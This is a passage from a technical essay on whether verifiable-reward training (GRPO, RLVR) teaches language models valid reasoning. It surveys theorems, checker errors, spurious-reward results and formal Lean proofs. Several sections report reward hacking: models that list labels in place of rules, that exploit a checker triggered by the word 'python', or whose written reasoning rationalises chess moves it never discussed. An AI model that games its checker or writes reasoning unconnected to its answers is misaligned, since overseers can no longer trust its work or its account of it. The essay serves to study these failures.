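The GRPO formula shows what an update does to a single feature of the attempts, such as an inference step or a shortcut. Suppose that $n$ of the $G$ attempts in a group are right, and that the feature appears in $k_+$ of the right attempts and $k_-$ of the wrong ones. Each right attempt has an advantage of $(1-n/G)/s$ and each wrong one has $-(n/G)/s$, where $s=\sqrt{(n/G)(1-n/G)}$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Adding up the advantages of the attempts that contain the feature, and dividing by $G$ as the update does, gives

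$$\frac{1}{G}\left[k_+\,\frac{1-n/G}{s}-k_-\,\frac{n/G}{s}\right]=s\left(\frac{k_+}{n}-\frac{k_-}{G-n}\right)$$

The factor $s$ is the same for every feature in the group, so the bracket decides which features gain. It is the feature's share of the right attempts minus its share of the wrong ones. For a group of eight with three right attempts:

| Feature | Right attempts with it | Wrong attempts with it | Difference in shares |
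|---|---|---|---|
| A valid step | 3 of 3 | 1 of 5 | +0.80 |
| A spurious rule that usually fails | 1 of 3 | 4 of 5 | −0.47 |
| A spurious rule that happens to work here | 3 of 3 | 0 of 5 | +1.00 |

The update reinforces the valid step less than the spurious rule that happened to work, because it favors whatever correlates with success. Validity matters only through its effect on that correlation. A feature that appears in all eight attempts scores zero, so the update doesn't correct a mistake the model makes every time.

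This simplified calculation leaves out clipping and treats a feature as if it had its own parameters, when changing one feature also changes others. But it shows that the argument works only if valid inference separates right attempts from wrong ones better than any other feature does.

### A proof for chains of inferences

Ran-Milo and colleagues study a task in which checked rewards select a deductive circuit. The input is a list of arrows, such as 7→2 and 2→9, that form two separate chains of $n$ points each, followed by a starting point on one of the chains. The model writes one point after another until it reaches the end of either chain. It earns a reward of 1 if it reaches the end of the chain it started on, and 0 otherwise, so random guessing earns one half on average.

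If 7→2 stands for "if 7, then 2", a step forward along an arrow is a valid inference, and a step backward is affirming the consequent. The researchers prove that a model can earn a nearly perfect reward even if most of its steps are backward, as long as it stays on its chain and eventually reaches the end. They also prove, assuming a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory, that a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot solve the task at every length unless it writes intermediate points before answering.

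Their main theorem concerns training on final answers alone. It states that the probability of a forward step rises to at least $1-\varepsilon$, for any $\varepsilon$ above zero, within a training time of order

$$\frac{n^2}{c\,\varepsilon^2}$$

where $c$ is the share of training problems that start close to the end of a chain. The model then also takes forward steps from starting points that never occurred in training.

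Easy problems are essential because on long chains a slightly better reasoner gets practically the same reward as a slightly worse one. For example, a model might move forward but have a 10% chance at each step of jumping to a random place, after which it is equally likely to finish at either end. It would solve one-step problems 95% of the time and 100-step problems 50.001% of the time. Cutting the jump rate to 9% would raise its success rate by half a percentage point on one-step problems and by less than 0.003 points on 100-step problems. Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that if every training problem is long, the model's behaviour stays almost unchanged for a time that grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

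The proof relies on strong assumptions. The transformer has a single layer with linear attention. Training changes only the attention weights, follows the exact average gradient instead of an estimate from sampled attempts, and starts from weights that treat all points alike. The training problems must be easy or hard, with none in between, although the researchers suspect that this condition is an artefact of the proof. In their experiments with small networks, learning still succeeded when they dropped most of these restrictions.

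Two other assumptions matter more for the selection argument. The first is that the model starts with a slight preference for forward steps over backward ones, so it already has a weak form of the right computation. The second is that the chains are random, so only the arrows carry information about the answer and there are no misleading patterns to learn. The theorem therefore shows that selection works when the argument's other premises hold, but it doesn't show whether they hold for language models.

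The researchers also trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on systems of equations, with difficulty set by the number of steps needed to reach the answer. Training only on problems of difficulty 15 gave 52.9% accuracy on new problems of that difficulty. Training on a mix of difficulties from 1 to 15 gave 96.2%, and a mix from 1 to 10 still gave 91.6%. This fits Liu and colleagues' experiments on unsolvable problems, in which models also needed easy problems first.

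### How a rare habit takes over

Tsilivis and colleagues also study pre-training. Their task is to multiply $d$ numbers, each +1 or −1. A fraction $p$ of the pre-training examples are long, with every running product written out before the answer. The others give only the answer.

A network easily learns to compute each running product from the one before, but learning to compute the product of dozens of numbers in one step is extremely hard. After pre-training, the model therefore writes a long, correct solution with probability $p$ and otherwise guesses, so its overall accuracy is $p+(1-p)/2$.

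If the model always writes its most probable token, it succeeds only when $p$ is above one third. It begins with the first number, which could be the first running product or a complete short answer. At this point, long examples, which continue, have weight $p$, and short examples with this answer, which stop, have weight $(1-p)/2$. When $p$ is below one third, stopping is more probable, so the model stops and its answer is no better than a coin flip.

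Now suppose that the researchers keep only the right attempts and train the model to imitate them. All the long attempts survive but only half of the short ones, so the share of long attempts becomes

$$p'=\frac{p}{p+(1-p)/2}=\frac{2p}{1+p}$$

The odds of a long attempt double in every round, so a starting share of 5% rises to 9.5%, 17.4%, 29.6% and 45.7%. The share passes one third in the fourth round, and a model that always picks the most probable token then goes from guessing to perfect accuracy.

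Tsilivis and colleagues prove this for a series of linear models, provided the long examples are not exponentially rare in $d$. But the reward in the theorem checks the whole attempt and accepts only a complete, correct chain or a correct answer with no steps. This excludes correct answers reached through faulty steps, the case that most worries critics of RLVR.

Their experiments with transformers partly make up for this. When the task used 50 numbers and a quarter of the examples were long, GRPO with a reward for only the answer raised accuracy from chance to 100% in a handful of updates, while next-token prediction alone was still at chance after about 10 million sequences. Rewarding only the answer was less reliable with their version of RFT, which became unstable if the model sampled its attempts too randomly. GRPO could also fail if it began too early in pre-training, even though the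 attempts grew longer.

The same thing seems to happen with ordinary mathematics. The researchers fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on GSM8K with only 5% of the solutions written out. GRPO then quickly raised its accuracy to that of a model fine-tuned with all of them written out.

In the multiplication task, the only alternative to the valid procedure is guessing, which is right half of the time. Long attempts use the procedure and are always right, so comparing attempts within a group favours it over short guesses. Real problems can often be answered by invalid reasoning that is more accurate than guessing.

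### Errors in the checker

The premise that valid inference determines the answer is plausible for mathematics and logic puzzles, but the model's reward comes from a checker, and checkers make mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such mistakes. Rule-based checkers for mathematics rarely accept a wrong answer, but they often reject a right one. In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct, mostly written in an unexpected language, format or notation. One checker, however, accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more. Tests for computer programs more often err by accepting incorrect code. For 28.5% of the tasks sampled from a set of software repairs, an automated attacker found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong.

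Some checker errors do little harm. Rad and colleagues define $J$ as the probability that the checker accepts a right attempt minus the probability that it accepts a wrong one. In their simplified model of GRPO, right solutions take over when $J$ is positive and wrong ones when it is negative, so errors that leave $J$ positive slow training without changing where it ends. They also trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python programs, adding artificial errors to the rewards, and accuracy switched from rising to falling near $J=0$, as predicted. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar experiment in which the rewards were reversed for 40% of questions. A Qwen2.5 model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. But a Llama model collapsed when only 30% were reversed.

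The same analysis makes precise Wen and colleagues' claim that rewarding right answers favours sound reasoning on average. Gupta and Joshi point out that if the goal is valid reasoning, an answer checker errs when it rewards a right answer reached through flawed steps. If valid attempts are right 90% of the time and invalid ones 27.5%, $J$ is the difference, 0.625, and valid reasoning should come to dominate.

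However, invalid attempts can have low accuracy on average even when some of them use a successful shortcut. Suppose one in ten invalid attempts uses a shortcut that is right 95% of the time, and the rest are right 20% of the time. Invalid attempts are still right 27.5% of the time on average, so $J$ is still 0.625, but the shortcut earns more reward than valid reasoning does.

### Shortcuts that are right often enough

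The theorem of Chen and colleagues identifies the winner in such a contest. They treat an attempt as two choices: the model picks a reasoning pattern $r$ for the question $q$, then produces an answer, which is right with probability $p_{\text{succ}}(r)$. If these success rates stay fixed during training, the best possible policy is

$$\pi^*(r\mid q)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(r\mid q)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{p_{\text{succ}}(r)}{\beta}\right)$$

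where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before training, $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for drifting away from that earlier model. Developers often use a $\beta$ of about 0.001. A pattern that is right 95% of the time then gains a factor of $e^{50}$, or about $5\times10^{21}$, over one that is right 90% of the time. In the end the most successful pattern takes practically all the probability, whether it is valid or not.

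A mediocre shortcut can earn more reward than valid reasoning, because a model can make slips while reasoning validly. If it carries out each step correctly 98% of the time, a 20-step derivation comes out right about 67% of the time, which is worse than a shortcut that is right 75% of the time. At 99.5% per step, the derivation comes out right about 90% of the time and does better than the shortcut. The outcome therefore depends largely on whether the model's steps become more accurate before the shortcut becomes dominant, a possibility that the assumption of fixed success rates leaves out.

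To see whether real training works this way, Chen and colleagues trained models on number puzzles, long arithmetic expressions and difficult competition problems. They sorted the solutions into patterns, partly with the help of another language model. After RLVR, the models used the more successful patterns more often. Each pattern's success rate often barely changed, most clearly in the number puzzles, so much of the gain came from choosing better among existing patterns. The sorting depends on accurate labels, and the patterns describe written text, such as how often a solution checks its own work.

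Training can also take a long time to make the best pattern dominant. If the second-best pattern succeeds more often than the model's initial average, training at first reinforces that pattern too. Chen and colleagues' bound on this delay grows faster than exponentially as the best pattern's initial probability falls. When two patterns are equally successful, the outcome depends on how common each was at the start. Rad and colleagues prove that among solutions that are always right, GRPO without a drift penalty moves all the probability to the one that was most common at the start. If a base model uses a perfectly reliable shortcut more often than a proof, this kind of training will widen the gap.

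Models do find such shortcuts. Gupta and Joshi describe a benchmark in which the model should work out a logical rule from labelled examples, but the checker only tests whether the model's rule gives the right labels. Models trained with RLVR often listed the labels instead of finding a rule, and one model did this on up to 74% of the hard tasks. The survey also covers experiments by Egashira and colleagues, who built faulty checkers on purpose. When the checker accepted any attempt that contained the word "python", accuracy on arithmetic fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker. When the trigger word worked only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it.

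Defenders of the selection argument can reply that these are faults of particular problem sets and checkers. A stricter check in the logical-rule benchmark kept the models' rewards in line with their real performance. In a problem set like ScaleLogic, where the candidate conclusions look alike, it is hard to think of a shortcut that would be right 90% of the time. But the second premise then depends on the training data. It may hold for a carefully built set of logic problems, but it is much less certain for hundreds of thousands of mathematics problems collected from the web.

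### Gains from random rewards

A more puzzling objection is that models can improve even when the reward carries no information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of the problems in MATH-500.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
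| The model's own most common answer before training | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

When a coin flip decides the reward, every feature is on average equally common in rewarded and unrewarded attempts. The group-comparison formula therefore predicts random drift rather than a 21-point gain.

Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, which the formula leaves out. Clipping typically stops an update from pushing a token's probability more than 20% above or below its previous value. A token with a probability of 0.9 can't reach its upper limit of 1.08, but it can reach its lower limit of 0.72. Random pushes up and down therefore tend to favour tokens that the model already strongly prefers. In runs without clipping, accuracy rose or fell by chance.

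Before training, the model already wrote Python code in 65% of its attempts, although it could not run the code. After training, it did so in more than 90%. Before training, attempts with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. If those two rates had stayed the same, the shift towards code would have raised accuracy by about 10 points, roughly half of the gain. Shao and colleagues suggest that other habits also changed, such as how often the model repeated itself.

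The effect depends heavily on the model. Llama and OLMo models gained little from random or wrong rewards, or got worse. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the difference to contamination, meaning that test problems were in Qwen's pre-training data. The main evidence, cited by Gupta and Joshi, is that when given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, and Llama 3.1 8B for only 3.8%. On freshly generated arithmetic problems, *Reasoning or Memorization?* found steady gains only with correct rewards, and it concludes that GRPO had prompted Qwen to retrieve memorised answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also reports that Qwen3-8B gained from wrong rewards while Llama and OLMo models did not.

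Contamination may not be the full explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2026) argues that random rewards can help on uncontaminated problems too. According to Gupta and Joshi, the paper found gains in models outside the Qwen family and calculated that the bias from clipping is too small to act as a learning signal. They consider the question open because the studies used different models, prompts and clipping.

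On any of these accounts, training with random rewards brought out something the model had already learned in pre-training. This greatly weakens one common kind of evidence that informative rewards select useful computations, though it doesn't refute the claim. A Qwen model's gain on MATH-500 can't show that the reward selected valid inference, because random rewards produce most of the same gain.

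Experiments on fresh problems are more informative. In ScaleLogic, Wang and colleagues' model improved greatly when it was rewarded for right answers but not when it was rewarded at random. Correct rewards also had a clear advantage in Shao and colleagues' own results on AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data was collected. With correct rewards, the model's use of code rose at first, then fell as its reasoning in plain language became more accurate. This did not happen with random rewards.

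### What the base model has to supply

The remaining premise is that the base model already contains computations that track inference. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* supports this with experiments on nine pairs of base models and reasoning models made from them. It describes hybrids in which a classifier determines when to activate reasoning mechanisms found in the base model. The hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap between the base model and the reasoning model when the reasoning model was trained only with reinforcement learning, and 11% when it was trained by distillation. This suggests that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has.

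However, these mechanisms belong to categories of reasoning and need not be valid rules of inference. Chan and colleagues gave base models syllogism-like prompts, and most models completed the valid and the invalid form with the same kind of copying, which is a reason to doubt that they had learned valid rules. If copying is the only mechanism a base model has, rewards may select a better way of copying.

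Defenders can answer that a weak ability is enough. In Rad and colleagues' model with a perfect checker, the share $p$ of wrong attempts changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,\big[p(1-p)\big]^{3/2}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Any success at all therefore starts the improvement, but it can be very slow. When 99% of attempts are wrong, $p$ falls about 127 times more slowly than when half are. When every attempt is wrong, the rate is zero and nothing changes. Rad and colleagues conclude that RLVR can re-weight the solutions that a base model already produces but can't create ones that had no probability to begin with.

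A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so a probability of exactly zero is rare in practice, and easier problems can provide the first successes. A model that learns a step on short problems can then repeat it on long ones, as in the chain task, but repeating a known step more often is a modest kind of novelty. The selection argument does not establish whether rewards can also build an inference procedure that the base model lacks altogether.

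### From written steps to circuits

Even if all four premises are true, they don't establish the conclusion about circuits, because the reward depends on the text that a model writes, and different internal computations can produce the same text. A network that draws an inference gets the same reward as one that picks its answer by a shortcut and then writes the same steps, so the reward alone can't favour the first over the second. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) raises a related problem in its title, which is that the written reasoning may not produce the answer.

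The chain theorem avoids this difficulty because the network is small. With one layer and fixed output weights, the model can move forward reliably only if its attention goes from each point to the arrow that leaves it. The behaviour therefore determines the circuit, and the circuit mirrors the structure of the problem. A language model has dozens of layers and can produce the same forward steps in many ways.

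A defender might say that one general circuit is more economical than many special cases, and that training tends to find economical solutions. Ran-Milo and colleagues offer some support for this. In their theorem, training settles on direct forward steps even though long detours could earn almost the same reward. In 98 of 100 correct solutions to equation problems with a single chain of dependencies, their trained Qwen model traced the chain back from the unknown and then calculated forward along it. But another language model judged this from the written solutions, which many different circuits could have produced.

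## Whether a correct answer guarantees valid reasoning

Researchers can read a model's chain of thought far more easily than they can trace its circuits, so they can test the more modest claim that a model rewarded only for right answers learns to write valid steps. Wen and colleagues support this claim with a theorem and measurements.

### A theorem about correct chains

The theorem concerns a single training question. A chain of thought counts as correct if it contains the logic needed to reach the answer, without errors. Let $p$ be the probability that the model writes a correct chain. Let $\alpha$ be the probability of a right answer after a correct chain, and $\beta$ the probability after an incorrect one. The main assumption is that $\alpha$ is greater than $\beta$. Wen and colleagues call this the Logic Prior because they believe pre-training has already taught the model enough facts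 and logic to make it true.

In a large group of attempts with some right and some wrong answers, the average advantages under GRPO are then

$$\text{correct chains: } \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \qquad\quad \text{incorrect chains: } -\frac{p\,(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The first is always positive and the second always negative, so on average each update makes correct chains more likely. This is the earlier comparison of right and wrong attempts, with the correctness of the chain as the feature. For example, if 20% of chains are correct, $\alpha$ is 0.9 and $\beta$ is 0.3, then 42% of answers are right and $\sigma$ is about 0.49. Correct chains get an average advantage of +0.97 and incorrect ones −0.24.

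The assumption is mild, since a correct chain nearly always ends in the right answer. But the strength of the effect depends on the gap between $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and the theorem doesn't cover how that gap changes during training. Wen and colleagues expect it to widen as the model's reasoning improves and it loses false beliefs and spurious correlations. The reward doesn't ensure this, because a model can also improve its score by reaching right answers more often through incorrect chains.

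Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can fail when a base model has strong biases or false beliefs. They suspect this is why the chains of thought from DeepSeek's R1-Zero were hard to read and mixed languages. They also note that the theorem covers only the training process and doesn't guarantee that better chains carry over to new questions.

The pressure towards correct chains also weakens once most answers are right. Suppose that 70% of chains are correct and always reach the right answer, while the other 30% are flawed but reach it 95% of the time. Then 98.5% of answers are right, and about 79% of groups of 16 attempts contain only right answers. Those groups contribute nothing to the update, although nearly a third of the chains are still wrong.

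### How often valid steps accompany right answers

To measure this, Wen and colleagues used their stricter version of pass@k, called CoT-Pass@K. If $D$ of $G$ attempts have both a right answer and a correct chain, it is

$$1-\binom{G-D}{K}\Big/\binom{G}{K}$$

Suppose a model answers a problem correctly in three of eight attempts, but one of the three uses faulty reasoning. At $K=4$, its pass@k is 0.93, and its CoT-Pass@K is 0.79 because that metric excludes the correct answer with faulty reasoning.

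Checking the reasoning in thousands of long solutions by hand would have cost too much, so the researchers used an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek as the judge. It checked for errors in calculation, logic and concepts, and for missing steps. It judged every solution three times, and the researchers reported results for solutions that passed at least one, at least two or all three checks. If the judge approves a flawed solution 20% of the time, it will approve it all three times only 0.8% of the time, provided that its errors are independent. The errors probably aren't independent, because the same model judges the same text each time.

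The researchers also inspected some of the verdicts themselves. One problem concerns the length of a diagonal of a rhombus whose four vertices lie on a hyperbola. The base model argued that the rhombus must be a square because its diagonals are perpendicular. Every rhombus has perpendicular diagonals, so that doesn't follow, but the model still got the right answer.

The main comparison was between Qwen2.5-32B and DAPO-Qwen-32B, which other researchers had trained from it with RLVR on 17,000 mathematics problems. DAPO-Qwen-32B scored higher at every $K$ on two AIME competitions, with a larger lead on AIME 2025, where contamination is not a concern. The difference was smaller on MATH-500 and AMC23, and RLVR brought no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics problems. RLVR also brought no clear improvement at large $K$ in mathematics when it was applied to a 7-billion-parameter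 model that had already been trained on R1's solutions.

Wen and colleagues also repeated the DAPO training run and judged the chains as training progressed. The chains began to improve within the first 20 steps. After 400 steps, the model answered most training questions correctly almost every time, but on the median question only about 70% of the right answers came with a correct chain. The formula predicts this result because the pressure to improve the chains fades during training.

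In a further experiment, they fine-tuned the base model on chains from successive stages of the run. Chains from later stages were better training data, even those in which the judge had found errors, so the chains were evidently improving in some way besides strict correctness.

In *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediates*, Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026) found a much lower share of valid chains. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO on 769 logic problems that ask whether a statement is true or false given some premises. Rewarding the answer and its format raised accuracy on hard problems from 46.0% to 91.3%. The share of attempts with both a right answer and a valid chain, as judged by a larger language model, rose only from 9.0% to 22.0%. The share of right answers that had valid chains therefore rose from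 about 20% to about 24%.

If valid chains always lead to right answers, these figures imply that $\beta$, the rate at which invalid chains reach the right answer, rose from about 0.41 before training to 0.89 after it. The gap between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ therefore shrank from 0.59 to 0.11, whereas Wen and colleagues expected it to widen.

Part of the difference between the two studies probably comes from the problems. A guess between "true" and "false" is right half the time, while an AIME answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999. The studies also used different judges, and a strict judge may reject a valid solution for skipping a step. Longer solutions are also less likely to be free of errors. If 94.6% of assertions are correct, as in ScaleLogic, and errors fall at random, only about 6% of solutions with 50 assertions would have no errors. A solution that fails may therefore still consist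 mostly of correct steps.

### Whether the answer depends on the chain

A chain may also have no influence on the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, propose two measures of how chains and answers are connected. The first, the causal importance of reasoning (CIR), compares the model's confidence in its answer after part of the chain with its confidence after the whole chain:

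$$\text{CIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\text{JS}\big(p_k,\;p_T\big)$$

$T$ is the length of the chain in tokens, and $p_k$ is the probability that the model gives its answer if it has to stop after $k$ tokens. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probabilities are equal and increases with the difference between them. If the model is just as confident at the start as at the end, CIR is 0. If its confidence jumps from 5% to 95% halfway through, CIR is about 0.25, using natural logarithms.

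The second measure, the sufficiency of reasoning (SR), tests whether a reader could get the answer from the chain alone. The researchers delete the answer from the chain and give the rest to another model, GPT-4o mini, once with the question and once without it. SR is the share of cases in which GPT-4o mini reaches the same answer both times.

Neither measure tests validity. The solution about the rhombus could score well on both, because a false step can still influence the answer and make that answer clear to a reader. But low scores are a reason to doubt that the chain explains where the answer came from.

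The researchers used RLVR to train three Qwen2.5 models and an instruction-tuned Llama model on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles and exercises. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17. Both rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On 18 tasks the final CIR was below 0.1, which the researchers take to mean that the model had in effect chosen its answer before writing.

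CIR will also be low, at about 0.05 for the same jump in confidence, if a model works out the answer in the first tenth of its chain and spends the rest checking it. But a second experiment supports the researchers' interpretation. They trained the model again on the same tasks and made it answer immediately. On tasks where both measures had ended up low, the version that wrote a chain was on average 5 points less accurate than the version that didn't, while on the other tasks it was 18 points more accurate. So on the first set of tasks, RLVR didn't need written reasoning to improve the answers.

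A few good examples before RLVR made a large difference. The researchers took eight tasks with CIR and SR near zero and had a stronger model, OpenAI's o3-mini, write out solutions. They then fine-tuned the model on the reasoning in those solutions, without the final answers, and applied RLVR as before:

| Worked examples before RLVR | Final CIR | Final SR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
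| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without examples and reached 50% to 63% with the larger sets of examples. Without examples, adding CIR or SR to the reward also raised both measures and didn't lower accuracy. But this didn't reliably improve accuracy on tasks that the model could hardly ever solve.

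Training before RLVR had a similar influence in chess. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) fine-tuned two versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. One learned to name the best move immediately. The other learned to write out the best line of play, four to six moves by alternating sides, and to estimate how much it would gain. Both also trained on some other chess data. The researchers then trained both versions to reason before answering, with rewards based on a chess engine's assessment of their answers.

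In the table, move quality runs from 0 for the worst legal move to 1 for the best. A larger language model assigned the reasoning score, out of 10, based on how effective and efficient the reasoning was and how well it matched the chosen move.

| Training | Legal moves played | Move quality | Legal moves among those mentioned | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 0.56 | 12% | 6.3 |
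| Best moves | 55% | 0.62 | 48% | 5.0 |
| Best moves, then rewards | 98% | 0.82 | 83% | 2.2 |
| Best lines | 52% | 0.60 | 48% | 4.9 |
| Best lines, then rewards | 93% | 0.75 | 88% | 5.1 |
| Both, then rewards | 98% | 0.83 | 90% | 4.8 |

A model trained first on best moves and then with rewards played chess well, but its reasoning often had little to do with its moves. In one case it discussed moving the king and activating the rooks, then played b2 to b3, a move it had never mentioned. The researchers suggest that this model had learned to pick good moves directly and then rationalise them. When a version trained on lines of play was given the same rewards, its reasoning stayed connected to its moves.

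The reasoning scores are rough. The judge ignored factual accuracy by design, so the untrained model got the highest score even though it mentioned mostly illegal moves. The judge's ratings of how well the reasoning matched the move correlated with those of the two human experts at only 0.68 and 0.43. Still, one model's score fell from 5.0 to 2.2 while its play greatly improved, which suggests that better answers don't require better reasoning.

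### Rewards for valid steps

Developers can also reward valid steps directly when a problem has a precise logical form, because an automated logic solver such as Z3 can check each step. The solver searches for a way to make the step's premises true and its conclusion false. If none exists, the step is valid.

Chen, Zhou and Zhang had their model write a structured list of steps alongside its reasoning. Each entry gives a conclusion in formal notation, the earlier statements it depends on and the rule that connects them. A prover checks every step. The reward is 1 if the answer is right and all steps pass, 0.3 if the answer is right but some step fails, 0.1 if the answer is wrong but in the correct format, and 0 otherwise.

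This changes which attempts GRPO reinforces. Suppose that two of eight attempts are fully verified, four have right answers but a failed step, and two have wrong answers in the correct format. The mean reward is 0.425, and the advantages are +1.68, −0.37 and −0.95 respectively, so the four attempts with a failed step become less likely. If every right answer received a reward of 1 and the others 0.1, those four would have an advantage of +0.58, the same as the verified ones.

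The next table gives the share of right answers, followed by the share of attempts with both a right answer and a valid chain, in per cent:

| Test | Reward for answers | Reward for verified steps |
|---|---|---|
| Logic problems, hard | 91.3 / 22.0 | 93.0 / 76.1 |
| Logic problems, newly generated | 87.0 / 11.9 | 91.9 / 56.1 |
| Knights and Knaves, 3 characters | 99.8 / 68.6 | 99.3 / 90.3 |
| Knights and Knaves, 8 characters | 94.3 / 47.9 | 97.4 / 80.9 |

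Checking the steps more than tripled the share of valid chains on the hard logic problems without reducing accuracy. The model could therefore produce valid chains more often than it did under answer-only rewards. However, the prover checks only the formal list, so it can miss claims that appear only in the surrounding prose. The judge may also be more likely to approve reasoning with explicit steps.

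Two experiments with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model give more mixed results. *Logic-Verified GRPO* used Z3 to give partial credit for each valid step. With this reward, accuracy on conclusions that the premises neither prove nor refute rose from 41.7% to 55.6%, while answer-only rewards lowered it to 38.9%. These percentages match 15, 20 and 14 correct answers out of 36, so the drop may be a single question.

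*Rubric as Reward* gave separate scores for the answer, the format, the validity of the steps (checked with Z3), and two qualities that need judgement: use of the premises and completeness. The best version solved 51.8% of 166 hard problems, 6.6 percentage points (about 11 problems) more than the baseline. But training tended to improve the qualities a program could check and worsen the other two. An argument can be incomplete even if every step is valid, so rewarding validity alone doesn't ensure completeness.

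Outside formal puzzles, someone first has to translate ordinary language into logic. *LogicReward* (2025) combines a theorem prover with a translation method designed to reduce ambiguity. *Beyond Outcome Verification* (2026) avoids the translation by focusing on a field with explicit rules, the assessment of bias in medical studies. Checking each step against those rules raised a score that combines precision and recall by up to 6.5% compared with checking only the final verdict.

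### Proofs that a program can check

In formal mathematics, the answer is itself a proof. Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and their proofs as code, and its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. If an accepted proof earns a reward of 1 and a rejected proof earns 0, then $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0. The assumption behind Wen and colleagues' theorem then holds automatically, with the formal proof in place of the chain of thought.

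A valid formal proof is weak evidence that the reasoning a model writes beside it is valid. Chen, Zhou and Zhang also tried having their model follow each piece of reasoning with a Lean proof. Few of the proofs passed, and those that did usually consisted of a single command calling Lean's automatic simplifier. In those cases the simplifier had found the proof, which had little in common with the model's reasoning.

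The checker also doesn't verify that the code states the intended theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because 0 is a natural number in Lean and $0^3+0^3=0^3$. A false statement like this has no proof, but a similar mistake could turn a hard theorem into an easy one. For some recent results, a reader must read thousands of lines of definitions to be sure what the theorem means.

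In 2026, AI systems produced formal proofs of some of the best-known open problems in mathematics. In September, OpenAI published a proof, with a Lean version, that the equations of three-dimensional fluid flow can develop a singularity in finite time (The Next Web, *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*). In November, the Anthropic researcher Levent Alpöge used the company's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis. The Lean proof is 17.4 million lines long, according to Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

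Days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP conjecture. The theorem concerns the permanent, a quantity computed from a square table of numbers much like the determinant but without the minus signs. It states that no formula-like circuit of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent of an $n\times n$ table with a number of operations that grows only polynomially in $n$. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives Anthropic's lower bound as

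$$\exp\!\big(\Omega(\log^{4/3} n)\big)$$

where $\Omega$ means "at least a constant times". A polynomial $n^c$ equals $\exp(c\log n)$, and $\log^{4/3} n$ eventually exceeds $c\log n$ for every fixed $c$, so the bound outgrows every polynomial. An internal version of Claude found Anthropic's proof, wrote the paper and translated the proof into Lean, according to 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, a report in China's *Science and Technology Daily*. OpenAI's paper also came with a formal proof.

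The largest release was OpenAI's set of 722 manuscripts in October. According to Xena, about 45% came with Lean code. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered every main result.

These proofs show that AI systems can output very long deductions in which every step is valid, including for theorems no one had proved before, so they can't simply have memorised the proofs. The accompanying explanations can be much worse than the formal proofs. OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central statement about how hard it is to find approximate solutions, has a Lean certificate. But Aaronson (2026) recounts in *The Mathocalypse* that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz,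 who had worked on the problem for years, found OpenAI's paper impossible to read without AI help.

A valid final proof also reveals little about how often the model reasons validly. Suppose that a proof needs 1,000 lemmas and that a model proves each one correctly in 1% of its attempts. Without a checker, its chance of getting all of them right in one pass is $0.01^{1000}$, which is practically zero. If a checker tests each lemma's proof separately and the model tries again after every failure, about 100,000 attempts are enough. The final proof is then valid even though about 99% of the attempts failed. Succeeding in even 1% of attempts at hard lemmas takes considerable ability, as does choosing the right lemmas, but the whole proof is valid because the checker rejected the failed attempts.

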